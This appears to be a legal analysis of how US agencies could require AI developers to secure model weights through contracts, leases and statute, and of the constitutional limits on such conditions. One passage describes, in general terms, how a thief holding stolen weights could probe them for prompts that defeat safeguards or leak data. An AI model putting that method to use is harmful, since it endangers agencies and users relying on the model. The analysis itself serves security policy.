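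In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down President Bill Clinton's order barring agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labour law let employers replace strikers, and the court held that the president couldn't use procurement to take that right away. *Reich* is probably not a serious obstacle to weight security requirements, since no statute gives developers a comparable right to leave their models poorly protected.

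Courts disagreed over President Biden's 2021 order that contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that healthier workers would be absent less often. Judges in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits rejected this use of the Act. The Fifth Circuit objected that a president could use the same logic to make contractors certify that their employees took daily vitamins and lived in smoke-free homes. A Ninth Circuit panel accepted the mandate in 2023, but the court later vacated that decision because Biden had ended the mandate.

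The fullest defence of the narrow reading is the Ninth Circuit's *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), about Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The majority found no specific power that the wage order carried out. It added that the order failed even the nexus test, because the Labor Department expected it to cost contractors $1.7 billion a year and never showed that the savings would be larger. In a footnote, the majority held that the order also went too far by covering subcontractors, which could matter a great deal for AI developers because they are often subcontractors. The dissenting judge thought the order fell well within the president's power to direct how agencies write contracts.

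Two other appeals courts allowed the wage order. The Tenth Circuit (2024) did so in a case about outfitters on federal land, which the Supreme Court declined to review. The Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025) agreed in February, but *Order Vacating Opinion Texas v. Biden* (2025) withdrew that opinion in March because President Trump had revoked the wage order. Wiessner, a Reuters journalist, counted at least four appeals courts taking the narrow view and three taking the broad view in February 2025.

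The government asked the Ninth Circuit to vacate *Nebraska* too, according to Law360's *State of Nebraska, et al v. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, et al*. Judge Lin still cited the decision in August 2026 and did not describe it as vacated. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so either could challenge a security order in the Ninth Circuit, where judges are likely to be strictest.

The most recent dispute is over Trump's March 2026 order against "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by contractors. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that the order exceeds the Procurement Act (Proskauer, *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors’ “Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities” Challenged in Federal Lawsuit*, 2026). In October, Judge Adam Abelson of the federal court in Maryland declined to block the order while the case continues (Wiessner, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting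 DEI by federal contractors*, 2026). He reasoned that the order only prohibits discrimination that is already illegal. A weight-security clause couldn't rely on that reasoning, because it would create a new duty. The plaintiffs' lawyers also say the judge confined the order to work on the specific contract that contains the clause. If they are right, the ruling wouldn't support a condition on the rest of a company's business.

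### Three clauses under the test

If the president ordered every agency to put a weight-security clause in its AI contracts, the clause could protect the model the agency buys, every copy of that model, or all of the developer's frontier models, including those never sold to the government. The predictions in the table are judgements, since no court has considered such a clause.

| What the clause protects | Link to economy and efficiency | Nexus test | Narrow reading |
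|---|---|---|---|
| The model the agency buys | Direct | Very likely valid | Probably valid |
| Every copy of that model | Depends on what a thief could do to the agency's system | Probably valid with good evidence | Uncertain |
| Models never sold to the government | Mostly indirect | Doubtful | Probably invalid |

The narrowest clause is easy to defend, because if someone tampers with the agency's model, the agency has paid for something it can't trust. Even under the narrow reading, officials can point to 41 U.S.C. § 3306(a), which lets an agency specify its needs and impose restrictive conditions necessary to meet them. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 also requires agencies to protect information systems that contractors run for them.

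The link weakens once the clause covers copies the government doesn't use. A theft from Elm's commercial servers would mainly harm people outside the government, and the Procurement Act is about the cost and quality of government buying. The Ninth Circuit was wary of reading a broad statement of purpose as a grant of broad power. It noted that the Defense Production Act has a similar structure and a national security purpose clause, yet surely doesn't let a president impose whatever industrial regulation might make the country safer.

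Shared weights could restore the link between the contract and the security of Elm's commercial copy, because stealing that copy could help a thief attack the system the agency paid for. The thief can experiment on the stolen model for months without Elm noticing. By calculating how small changes to a prompt affect the model's answer, the thief can search systematically for inputs that defeat its safeguards or make it reveal confidential data. Those inputs should also work on the agency's system if it has no other defence. The agency might then have to take the system offline, retrain the model and check its past work.

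That argument is weaker for a custom version such as Claude Gov, because further training may remove some of the flaws a thief finds in the original. Officials will also struggle to argue that a theft makes a closed model unacceptably risky if agencies buy open-weight models, whose weights anyone can study, for similar work. They would need to show that agencies use the open models for less sensitive tasks or protect them with extra defences.

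Evidence about cost would matter too. Suppose a theft of Elm's commercial weights would cost agencies $200 million in repairs and retesting, and the clause would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 20% to 5%. The clause would then save agencies an expected $30 million a year. If Elm raised its federal prices by $20 million a year to pay for the security, agencies would still save $10 million a year overall. If Elm raised prices by $50 million, agencies would lose $20 million a year. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a court could strike down the clause in the second case. The D.C. Circuit's test is lenient, and an order can pass it even when there is a fairly obvious case that the order might raise procurement costs, according to Notice & Comment, a blog run by the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

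A clause covering models never sold to the government is the hardest to justify. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Labor Department wanted an insurer to follow the anti-discrimination rules for federal contractors. The insurer sold workers' compensation policies to contractors but had no federal contract of its own. Each policy covered a customer's federal and private work together, and the Fourth Circuit found the connection to the government's costs too remote. A model never sold to the government is further from a federal purchase than those policies were.

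Officials could narrow the gap by focusing on how the unsold model affects the purchased one. Elm's newer model might sit on the cluster used to train the Pentagon's next version, so an intruder who reached the newer model could also corrupt that version. The newer model might also generate training data for it. A clause that protected any system from which an intruder could alter a purchased model would have a much better chance than one that covered every model above a certain capability. But it would leave out a dangerous unsold model on a separate network.

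Hegseth's ban on military contractors having any commercial dealings with Anthropic clearly went too far. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin recorded the government's concession that no statute allowed it. Lin also observed that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. Suppliers may therefore obey a condition long before anyone tests whether it is lawful.

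### Public comment and the deviation shortcut

Even a valid presidential order usually has to become a contract rule. Under 41 U.S.C. § 1707, agencies must publish a procurement policy for public comment if it has a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. The comment period is normally at least 30 days, and the policy can't take effect until 60 days after publication. Officials can waive these requirements temporarily in urgent and compelling circumstances. A clause requiring SL4 for all of a developer's weights would easily count as significant.

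Courts can then review the rule itself. The Ninth Circuit held in *Nebraska* that an agency can't avoid this review by saying that the president ordered the policy. It also held that the Labor Department acted arbitrarily by failing to consider alternatives to a $15 minimum wage. An agency that demanded SL4 for every copy should therefore explain why SL3, a later deadline or protection for only its own copy wouldn't be enough.

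Class deviations are much faster. The government used one in spring 2026 to put Trump's DEI order into contracts (Morgan Lewis, *GovCon Update*, 2026), and GSA used one for its AI clause. But section 1707 covers any "procurement policy, regulation, procedure, or form" with a significant cost. There is a good argument that an expensive clause added to a whole class of contracts fits that description.

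Litigation over the DEI order may clarify which contract conditions agencies can impose without a new statute. A group of states argues that agencies broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them (FOX 13 Seattle's *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*, 2026). The administration has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying the order falls within settled law (Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*).

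GSA reduced its legal risk by collecting comments on drafts before it issued its deviation, which is a sensible model for weight security. A deviation is also easy for the next official to withdraw, so developers have less reason to spend years building defences to satisfy one.

### Competition and customary terms

Competition law limits what an agency can demand in a particular purchase. Under section 3306(a), a civilian agency may include a restrictive condition only if the condition is necessary to meet the agency's needs or is "authorized by law". The Pentagon has a nearly identical rule. If an SL4 minimum excluded every developer but one, the agency would have to show that it needed SL4. It would probably succeed for a model that helps analyse secret intelligence, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears many contract disputes, gives agencies extra latitude when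 a requirement concerns national defence. It would have much more trouble justifying SL4 for a model that drafts replies to routine letters.

Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, an agency's contract for a commercial product should, as far as practicable, contain only clauses that implement an applicable law or executive order, or that match customary commercial practice. Hosted models are commercial products, and ordinary customers rarely ask a developer to protect every copy of its weights, so a contracting officer who wanted that term would normally need a waiver. An executive order could supply the authority instead, but only if it was valid under the Procurement Act.

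The administration is also pushing agencies to buy more commercial products, as Morgan Lewis reports, which makes unusual security terms less attractive to officials. If banks and hospitals began asking for SL3 in their AI contracts and developers agreed, an agency could more easily call SL3 customary.

### Bid protests

A company that wants to compete for a contract can challenge its terms in a bid protest, either at GAO or in the US Court of Federal Claims. It generally has to object before bids are due. The agency normally can't award the contract while GAO considers the protest, which can take up to 100 days. Outsiders who think the security terms are too weak can't file a protest, because a protester needs a direct economic interest in the contract.

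Contractors can still challenge a condition that a presidential order requires. In 2022 Biden required agreements with labour unions on federal construction projects worth more than $35 million. For one project, the agency required such an agreement even though its market research had found that it wouldn't improve economy or efficiency, according to an opinion of the US Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the court ruled for the contractors who protested. A developer would have a similar argument if an agency's engineers had advised that SL4 was unnecessary and officials demanded it because of a presidential order.

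A successful legal challenge may not stop the purchase. In a case described by the law firm Pillsbury, the tax service used an executive order on digital payments to justify awarding a contract without competition. The court found the justification legally deficient but let the work continue and gave the agency 30 days to write a better one. A developer's choice of legal claims also matters. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, partly because Anthropic mentioned specific procurement statutes only in passing.

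### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon can avoid many of these rules by using an other transaction agreement. Congress has authorised these agreements for research, prototypes and production that follows a successful prototype. They fall outside the FAR, and the preference for customary terms doesn't apply. The Pentagon must still use competition to award prototype agreements as far as practicable. A disappointed company can protest in fewer circumstances, often only by arguing that the agency shouldn't have used this kind of agreement.

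An official could therefore ask Elm to protect every copy of its weights without finding a clause in the FAR, waiting for public comment or showing that the term is customary. But no standard clause sets a minimum, so Elm could also negotiate the term away, and the flexibility helps whichever side has more bargaining power.

The public usually can't tell what the two sides agreed. Tillipman points out that OpenAI described its Pentagon arrangement in 2026 as an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying its legal form, so outsiders couldn't tell which disputes procedure applied. The full text wasn't public either. The Pentagon can withhold a company's proposal and confidential technical information from public-records requests for five years. The government could publish the required security level without revealing how a company meets it. Otherwise, Elm's competitors and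 most members of Congress wouldn't know whether the Pentagon had asked for SL4 or set no security requirement.

### Land

The laws on leasing land give officials more freedom than the Procurement Act. Under 10 U.S.C. § 2667, the Army, Navy and Air Force may lease land they don't currently need on terms that "promote the national defense" or are in the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value. A lease can last longer than five years only if officials find that the longer term meets the same standard. Officials can revoke a lease at any time unless they agree to give up that right.

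The Energy Department can similarly lease out unneeded property at sites it is closing or reconfiguring, under 42 U.S.C. § 7256. It can set terms that promote national security or the public interest. Leases normally last up to ten years, but renewals can be longer. The department can also lease some land under the Atomic Energy Act.

Both leasing standards allow officials to consider how a stolen model might harm the country. The Army could require SL4 for any frontier model that a tenant or its customers train on the site, without showing that the requirement saves agencies money. It could also keep the right to revoke the lease after a serious security failure, though lenders might refuse to finance a $2 billion data centre on those terms.

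The statutes are less clear about copies stored elsewhere. Officials could argue that a model trained on Army land is just as dangerous if somebody steals it from another building, so the required protection should apply wherever the weights are stored. A tenant would reply that Congress gave the Army power over its land, not over the tenant's whole business. The officials' argument seems strong for models trained on the site but weak for models that have never been there.

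| Route | Public comment first? | Competition rules | Preference for customary commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contract rule | Yes, if significant | Apply in full | Applies |
| Class deviation | Disputed | Apply in full | Applies |
| Other transaction agreement | No | Looser | Doesn't apply |
| Lease of federal land | Usually no | Separate leasing rules | Doesn't apply |

If the Army takes computing as part of the rent, the deal may count partly as a purchase, and some procurement rules could apply to that part.

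### What section 1513 changes

Section 1513 removes much of the Pentagon's need to rely on the Procurement Act. Congress has directly ordered security rules for the Pentagon's AI, so officials don't have to prove that each rule saves money. The section also makes the restrictive conditions it requires easier to justify under competition law, because they are "authorized by law", and under the commercial-terms preference, because the clauses would implement a statute.

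The Pentagon would still have to seek public comment on a significant rule and give good reasons for it. It would also need a separate instruction for other transaction agreements, because a change to the DFARS doesn't automatically bind agreements outside the acquisition rules. Section 1513 covers companies with a "contract or other agreement", according to the text in AGORA, and the Pentagon could use its power to "take other similar action" to reach those agreements.

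Section 1513 gives civilian agencies no new power. A president could order them to copy the Pentagon's standard, but would need to defend the order under the Procurement Act. Supporters would say section 1513 shows that Congress regards securing model weights as a normal part of buying AI. Opponents could borrow an argument from *Nebraska*, where the majority pointed out that Congress had passed three specific laws on contractors' wages and had put nothing similar in the Procurement Act. They would say Congress knew how to require protection for model weights and chose to require it only at the Pentagon.

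## When does a security condition violate the Constitution?

A condition can be unconstitutional even if Congress has authorised it. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. For example, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy from Elm, the invented developer, but it can't offer Elm a contract on condition that its chief executive stops criticising the president.

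If the Pentagon may refuse Elm a contract, offering one on unwelcome terms seems to leave Elm no worse off, since Elm can turn it down. Judges once accepted that reasoning. In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, ruled against a policeman who had sued after his city dismissed him for political activity, writing that he had "no constitutional right to be a policeman".

The modern reason for limiting the conditions government can set is that it hands out so many jobs, contracts and permits that it could use them to get people to give up rights it isn't allowed to take. But people can also lawfully give up constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit. A defendant who pleads guilty, for example, gives up a jury trial in the hope of a lighter sentence. Courts therefore can't forbid every such exchange, and they have never agreed on a single test for which ones are unconstitutional.

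### What the speech cases allow

In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas junior college declined to renew Robert Sindermann's one-year teaching contract after he publicly disagreed with its regents. He had no tenure, and the college could have let him go for almost any reason. The Supreme Court held that the college still couldn't do so to punish him for speaking, because that would indirectly suppress speech it had no power to ban.

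The Court extended this protection to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish under a contract with a Kansas county and persistently criticised its board, which ended the contract. The Court held 7–2 that a county can't end a contract in retaliation for speech, although courts must weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

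The government has much more freedom to decide what its money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court ruled 5 to 4 that the government could bar family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within federally funded projects. The majority reasoned that a clinic could still give that advice in a separate project paid for with other money.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013) made this distinction central to the test: a condition may define the programme that the government is funding, but it may not use the funding to control speech outside that programme. Congress had offered money to fight HIV and AIDS only to organisations with a policy that explicitly opposed prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–2. An organisation can't hold one belief while it spends federal money and the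 opposite belief the rest of the time, so the requirement controlled its speech outside the programme too.

The Court admitted that this line is hard to draw, because officials can describe a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition. An agency could say it is buying a secure model, or a model from a secure company. The second description would bring Elm's whole laboratory into the programme.

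*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is the most useful case for officials who want to require security. Some law schools restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people, and Congress made their universities' federal funding conditional on giving recruiters access. The Court upheld the condition unanimously because Congress could have ordered the schools to admit recruiters without violating the First Amendment. By the same reasoning, if Congress could constitutionally order every frontier developer to encrypt its weights, an agency can constitutionally require encryption in a contract.

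### The anti-diversity certifications

The most active litigation over contract conditions concerns diversity programmes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to require every contractor and grant recipient to certify that it ran no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violated anti-discrimination law. Recipients also had to agree that their compliance with that law was material to payment, which exposed them to False Claims Act cases.

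Judge Abelson, who later heard the challenge to Trump's 2026 order, blocked the requirement the following month. He was concerned that it could penalise contractors for conduct unrelated to their contracts, according to the legal directory Best Lawyers.

The Fourth Circuit overturned Abelson's injunction in February 2026. In *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, Diaz (2026) reasoned for the court that nobody has a constitutional right to run a programme that breaks the law, so a promise not to run one gives up no such right. The certification applied to "any programs", including those without federal money, which gave the judges "some pause, but not enough".

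The ruling was narrow because the challengers attacked the certification as written, before any agency had enforced it against them. To win, they had to show that a substantial number of its applications would be unconstitutional. A contractor that loses money over a lawful programme can still sue. Diaz also applied *AOSI* to a separate part of the orders, which told agencies to end equity-related grants. The government could stop funding such work, but ending a grant because an employee put pronouns in an email signature would raise a First Amendment problem.

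A federal judge in Illinois had taken a different view in April 2025, in a case brought by a group that trains women for skilled trades. Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades* quotes the judge's point that the First Amendment protects advocacy of breaking the law unless it amounts to incitement. A certification about "promoting" illegal programmes could therefore restrict lawful speech. The judge kept the injunction in October 2025, but it binds only the Labor Department, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins' *Illinois federal court upholds nationwide injunction of key part*. The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal in January 2026, and its judges were most critical of the government, which had not explained how lawful DEI differs from unlawful DEI (National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026)).

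Three days after the Fourth Circuit ruled, a Justice Department lawyer sent the decision to the Ninth Circuit to support the government in a related appeal, *San Francisco AIDS Foundation et al. v. Trump et al.* (Starcher, 2026).

Trump's March 2026 order on contractors avoids some of the earlier legal problems. Its clause covers discriminatory activities only "in connection with performance of the contract", according to the civil rights group LDF (2026). The challengers argue in their complaint, *NADOHE et al v. Trump* (2026), that the order treats most mentions of race as discrimination. Abelson disagreed in October, finding that they hadn't shown a likely free speech violation, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

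The government couldn't defend a clause on model weights as a restatement of existing law, but it would often have a simpler defence, because many security measures don't restrict speech. The litigation also suggests that officials should tie a condition to the contract where they can, and that a developer may not be able to win a challenge to a vague condition until an agency enforces it.

### Why the property cases probably don't apply

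An AI developer would prefer the stricter test that courts use for building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission feared that the larger house would block the view from the road. It would grant the permit only if the couple let the public walk across their beach, which would do nothing to protect the view. The Supreme Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus", or real connection, to the harm that the building would cause.

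*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a second requirement, "rough proportionality" between the government's demand and the effect of the proposed project. A shop owner in Oregon wanted to expand, and the city demanded land for flood control and a cycle path. The demands were connected to the risk of flooding and the extra traffic, but the city hadn't shown that the amount was reasonable. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money and to cases in which officials had refused the permit.

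If these tests applied to federal contracts, many security conditions would be hard to defend. An agency that spent $100 million a year on Elm's model would struggle to show that $650 million of security costs and delay was roughly proportional to any harm from the purchase.

Courts probably won't extend the permit cases to security conditions. Those cases begin with a demand for something the government would normally have to pay for, such as land. If Elm has to guard its weights, it still owns them, controls them and can sell access to them. The owners in those cases also needed permission to build on their own land, while a contract or lease offers the government's money or land. In 1999 the Supreme Court said it had not extended *Dolan* beyond demands for property in return for permission to build. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) applied the tests to conditions set by legislatures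 as well as by officials, but it too concerned a building permit.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is a closer precedent for AI developers. Monsanto had to give the government secret test data to register its pesticides, and the law let officials use some of the data when they considered other companies' applications. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but held that there was no taking if a company knew the terms and submitted its data anyway. The terms only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, a much easier test to meet.

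The property argument would be stronger if an agency demanded the weights themselves. Suppose Elm needed a federal wetlands permit to build a data centre on its own land, and officials demanded a free copy of its best model in return. That would look much more like *Koontz* than a demand that Elm protect the model from theft would.

### Five conditions

The predictions in the table are judgements, because no court has ruled on security conditions for model weights. They assume that the agency has statutory authority and isn't punishing the developer.

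| Condition | Right at stake | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and access control | Usually none | Valid |
| Unannounced inspections | Freedom from unreasonable searches | Valid for systems used in the contract, less certain elsewhere |
| Government review before publishing research | Free speech | Valid for government secrets, probably invalid for the developer's independent research |
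| No open release of any weights | Free speech, if weights are speech | Uncertain, though a ban limited to dangerous models would probably survive |
| Security for models unrelated to the contract | Usually none | Probably valid |

### Encryption and access control

Elm has no constitutional right to store its weights unencrypted or let every engineer copy them. Rules against these practices cost money to follow, but the Constitution doesn't generally protect companies from expensive rules. A court would ask only whether the rule was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and a rule that helps prevent theft by a foreign state easily meets that test. Most ordinary security duties, such as locked server rooms, access logs and limits on outgoing data, therefore raise no serious constitutional question.

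Elm's best challenge might be that a duty is too vague. Section 1513, for example, directs the Pentagon to require protection "similar to" that of national security systems. The government could cite *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) in response. In that case, the Supreme Court tolerated vague standards for arts grants because the government was acting as a patron, not a regulator. Diaz relied on *Finley* in the DEI case, but the vague language in that case was an instruction to officials. A contractor that misreads its own duty could face a fraud case, so a court might expect more precision. The Pentagon can fix the vagueness fairly easily by writing specific requirements.

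Access rules that determine who may work on a model are more sensitive. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to background checks that included questions about drug treatment and inquiries to their landlords and other references. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the checks, even assuming that the employees had a constitutional interest in privacy. Elm's staff would probably lose a similar case.

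But the government can't use security as a reason to exclude people for their beliefs or ancestry. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of certain communist organisations to work in defence plants, because it covered passive members who posed no threat. An agency worried about Chinese espionage could ask Elm to investigate an employee's foreign contacts, but a rule barring all Americans of Chinese descent would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

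A duty to report thefts compels a company to speak, but courts usually allow the government to require plain factual statements from businesses. A confidential report to a contracting officer is also easier to defend than a public warning. Elm would have a better argument if it had to certify that it agreed with the government's AI policy, since that would resemble the pledge in *AOSI*.

### Unannounced inspections

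The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to inspect a firm whose owner had refused him entry. Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement, but by 2015 the Court had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and vehicle scrapyards. AI development is unlikely to qualify because it has no general federal regulator.

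Congress might therefore be unable to order warrantless surprise inspections of every AI laboratory. This makes *FAIR* less helpful to the government, which would have to argue that Elm agreed to the inspections by signing the contract.

Two Supreme Court cases support that argument. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let officials inspect its accounts, and they found evidence of fraud. The Court held that the contractor had given up its claim to privacy in business records related to its Navy contracts, although it later vacated the judgment on other grounds. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Court let New York make a caseworker's home visit a condition of welfare payments.

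Elm's best reply would be that a contract for one product can't justify a search of the whole company. *Zap* refers to records related to the contracts, and the Ninth Circuit has been cautious about consent given in exchange for a benefit. In *United States v. Scott* (2006), a criminal defendant had agreed to searches of his home to be released before trial. The court held that his agreement wasn't enough by itself and that the search also had to be reasonable. A data centre gets less privacy protection than a home, but the principle could still help Elm.

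An inspection clause will probably be valid if it covers the systems that hold or produce the purchased model and limits inspectors to checking security. If Elm trains unsold models on the same cluster, the government has a decent reason to inspect the shared controls too. A clause that let officials search any office or any employee's messages at any time would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

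### Review before publishing research

Published papers can reveal research methods even when nothing is stolen, so an agency might want to review papers before they appear. But a rule that lets officials stop speech before publication is a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that even a law classifying dangerous AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

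The government's best precedent is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit any writing about the agency for review and then published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still enforced the agreement and made Snepp hand over the profits.

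Snepp held a position of trust and learned government secrets. Elm's engineers would be in a similar position if officials gave them classified intelligence about attackers, and the government could certainly review papers that drew on it. Elm's ordinary research is different because the government didn't supply it. Secrecy agreements have limits even for CIA officers. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit enforced a former officer's agreement only for classified information that wasn't already public.

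*Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991) is closer to Elm's situation. The National Institutes of Health wanted the power to stop researchers on an artificial-heart contract from publishing preliminary findings. Stanford refused and lost the contract. A federal district judge in Washington held that the condition violated the First Amendment, even though the government was paying for the research. A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the government would have an even weaker claim to control research it hadn't funded.

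A security condition is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if officials review only for government secrets, decide within a few weeks and give the developer a quick route to court. Officials could also negotiate a short delay in publishing a paper while Elm fixes a vulnerability it describes. Requiring Elm to let officials veto all of its research in return for a chatbot contract would probably be unconstitutional under *AOSI*.

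### Are model weights speech?

No appeals court has settled whether a ban on releasing weights openly violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think that the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, but not its weights. Engineers write, read and discuss training code, so it communicates ideas between people. People don't discuss a model's billions of parameters individually, and the weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose appearance may express something while its foundations and lift shafts serve a practical purpose.

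Critics of that view can answer that a language model's practical purpose is to produce language, so its function can't be separated from expression as neatly as a lift shaft's can. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study how a model works, much as they might publish a large data set. Even if weights are only a tool, they could still be protected, because the First Amendment sometimes protects the tools of speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

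The main precedents concern ordinary software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the source code, the version that people can read, was protected speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The panel had expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a machine runs, because Bernstein's case didn't involve any. Mark and Scher, who compare weights to object code, nevertheless read the panel as denying protection to object code.

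The Sixth Circuit also treated source code as speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), but it allowed courts to consider what the code does when they judge the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for decrypting DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted what the program could do, not any idea it expressed.

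*Corley* seems the best guide. Publishing weights communicates something to the researchers who study them, so a court could reasonably give it some protection. But publishing them also gives every user a working model, and the government can restrict that function for reasons unrelated to anyone's ideas.

### A ban on open release

Suppose the Pentagon offers Elm a contract on condition that it never publishes the weights of any model. Elm has a First Amendment claim only if weights are speech. In that case, its best challenge rests on *AOSI*, because the condition controls publications unrelated to the purchase.

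The government would reply that a direct ban would be constitutional, and that *FAIR* therefore allows the condition. Under the approach in *Corley*, it would have to show that the ban served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and didn't restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Its interest is strong when a model can break into power stations, since nobody can recall weights after release.

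A ban on publishing any model weights is much harder to defend. Elm might want to publish a small model that runs on a phone and is weaker than many that anyone can already download. Stopping it would do almost nothing for national security. The agency could write a narrower condition that covered only models that scored above a set level on capability tests, and let Elm ask for an exception. It could also ban Elm from releasing the version that the agency had paid it to customise. That would fit *Rust* because the restriction would apply to the funded project itself.

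### Models unrelated to the contract

A condition can require security for Elm's newer, unsold model without restricting what Elm says or publishes. The government can generally ask a contractor to do something extra outside the contract if that doesn't burden a constitutional right. Elm could argue that *AOSI* forbids this kind of reach outside the contract, and that the Fourth Circuit was uneasy about a certification covering "any programs", but both cases concerned speech.

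Elm could invoke the connection and proportionality tests from the permit cases, but it would have to persuade a court to extend them to contracts. The government would answer that Elm keeps its property and can decline the deal. The condition is therefore probably constitutional, but the president may lack statutory authority to impose it across the government, so Elm's lawyers would do better to start with that argument.

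The result could change if the agency added other duties. Inspections of the unsold model would raise the Fourth Amendment question, and a ban on publishing research about it would raise the First Amendment question. An agency mainly concerned about theft could avoid both questions by asking for encryption, isolated storage and an outside assessor chosen by Elm.

### When the motive is retaliation

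An otherwise lawful security condition violates the Constitution if officials impose it to punish speech. Under *Umbehr*, Elm would first have to show that its speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the decision. The government could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Suppose Elm's chief executive goes on television and criticises the Pentagon's use of AI. A week later the Pentagon demands that Elm meet SL4 and ends Elm's contract when it can't comply, while two competitors with the same capabilities and weaker security keep theirs. The demand might have been reasonable if the Pentagon had applied it to all three companies. The timing and the unequal treatment would suggest that security was an excuse, and an angry message from an official would make the case much stronger.

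Speech can be hard to separate from an ordinary commercial refusal. A company that rejects a contract term is usually just declining to sell on that term, and the government can buy elsewhere. If the company also explains its refusal publicly, the explanation is protected speech. In the Anthropic cases, Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit did not. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech.

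Secret standards make retaliation harder to prove, because a company can't easily show that officials treated it differently if it doesn't know what they asked of its competitors. Tillipman notes that the June order on frontier models gives developers no guaranteed process for contesting a classified designation. An agency that wanted its security conditions to survive in court could publish the standard before any dispute began, apply it to every model with similar capabilities and record why a company failed. Those steps would also protect a developer that had criticised the government and really did fail the standard, since officials would have to give it the same time to improve as everyone else.
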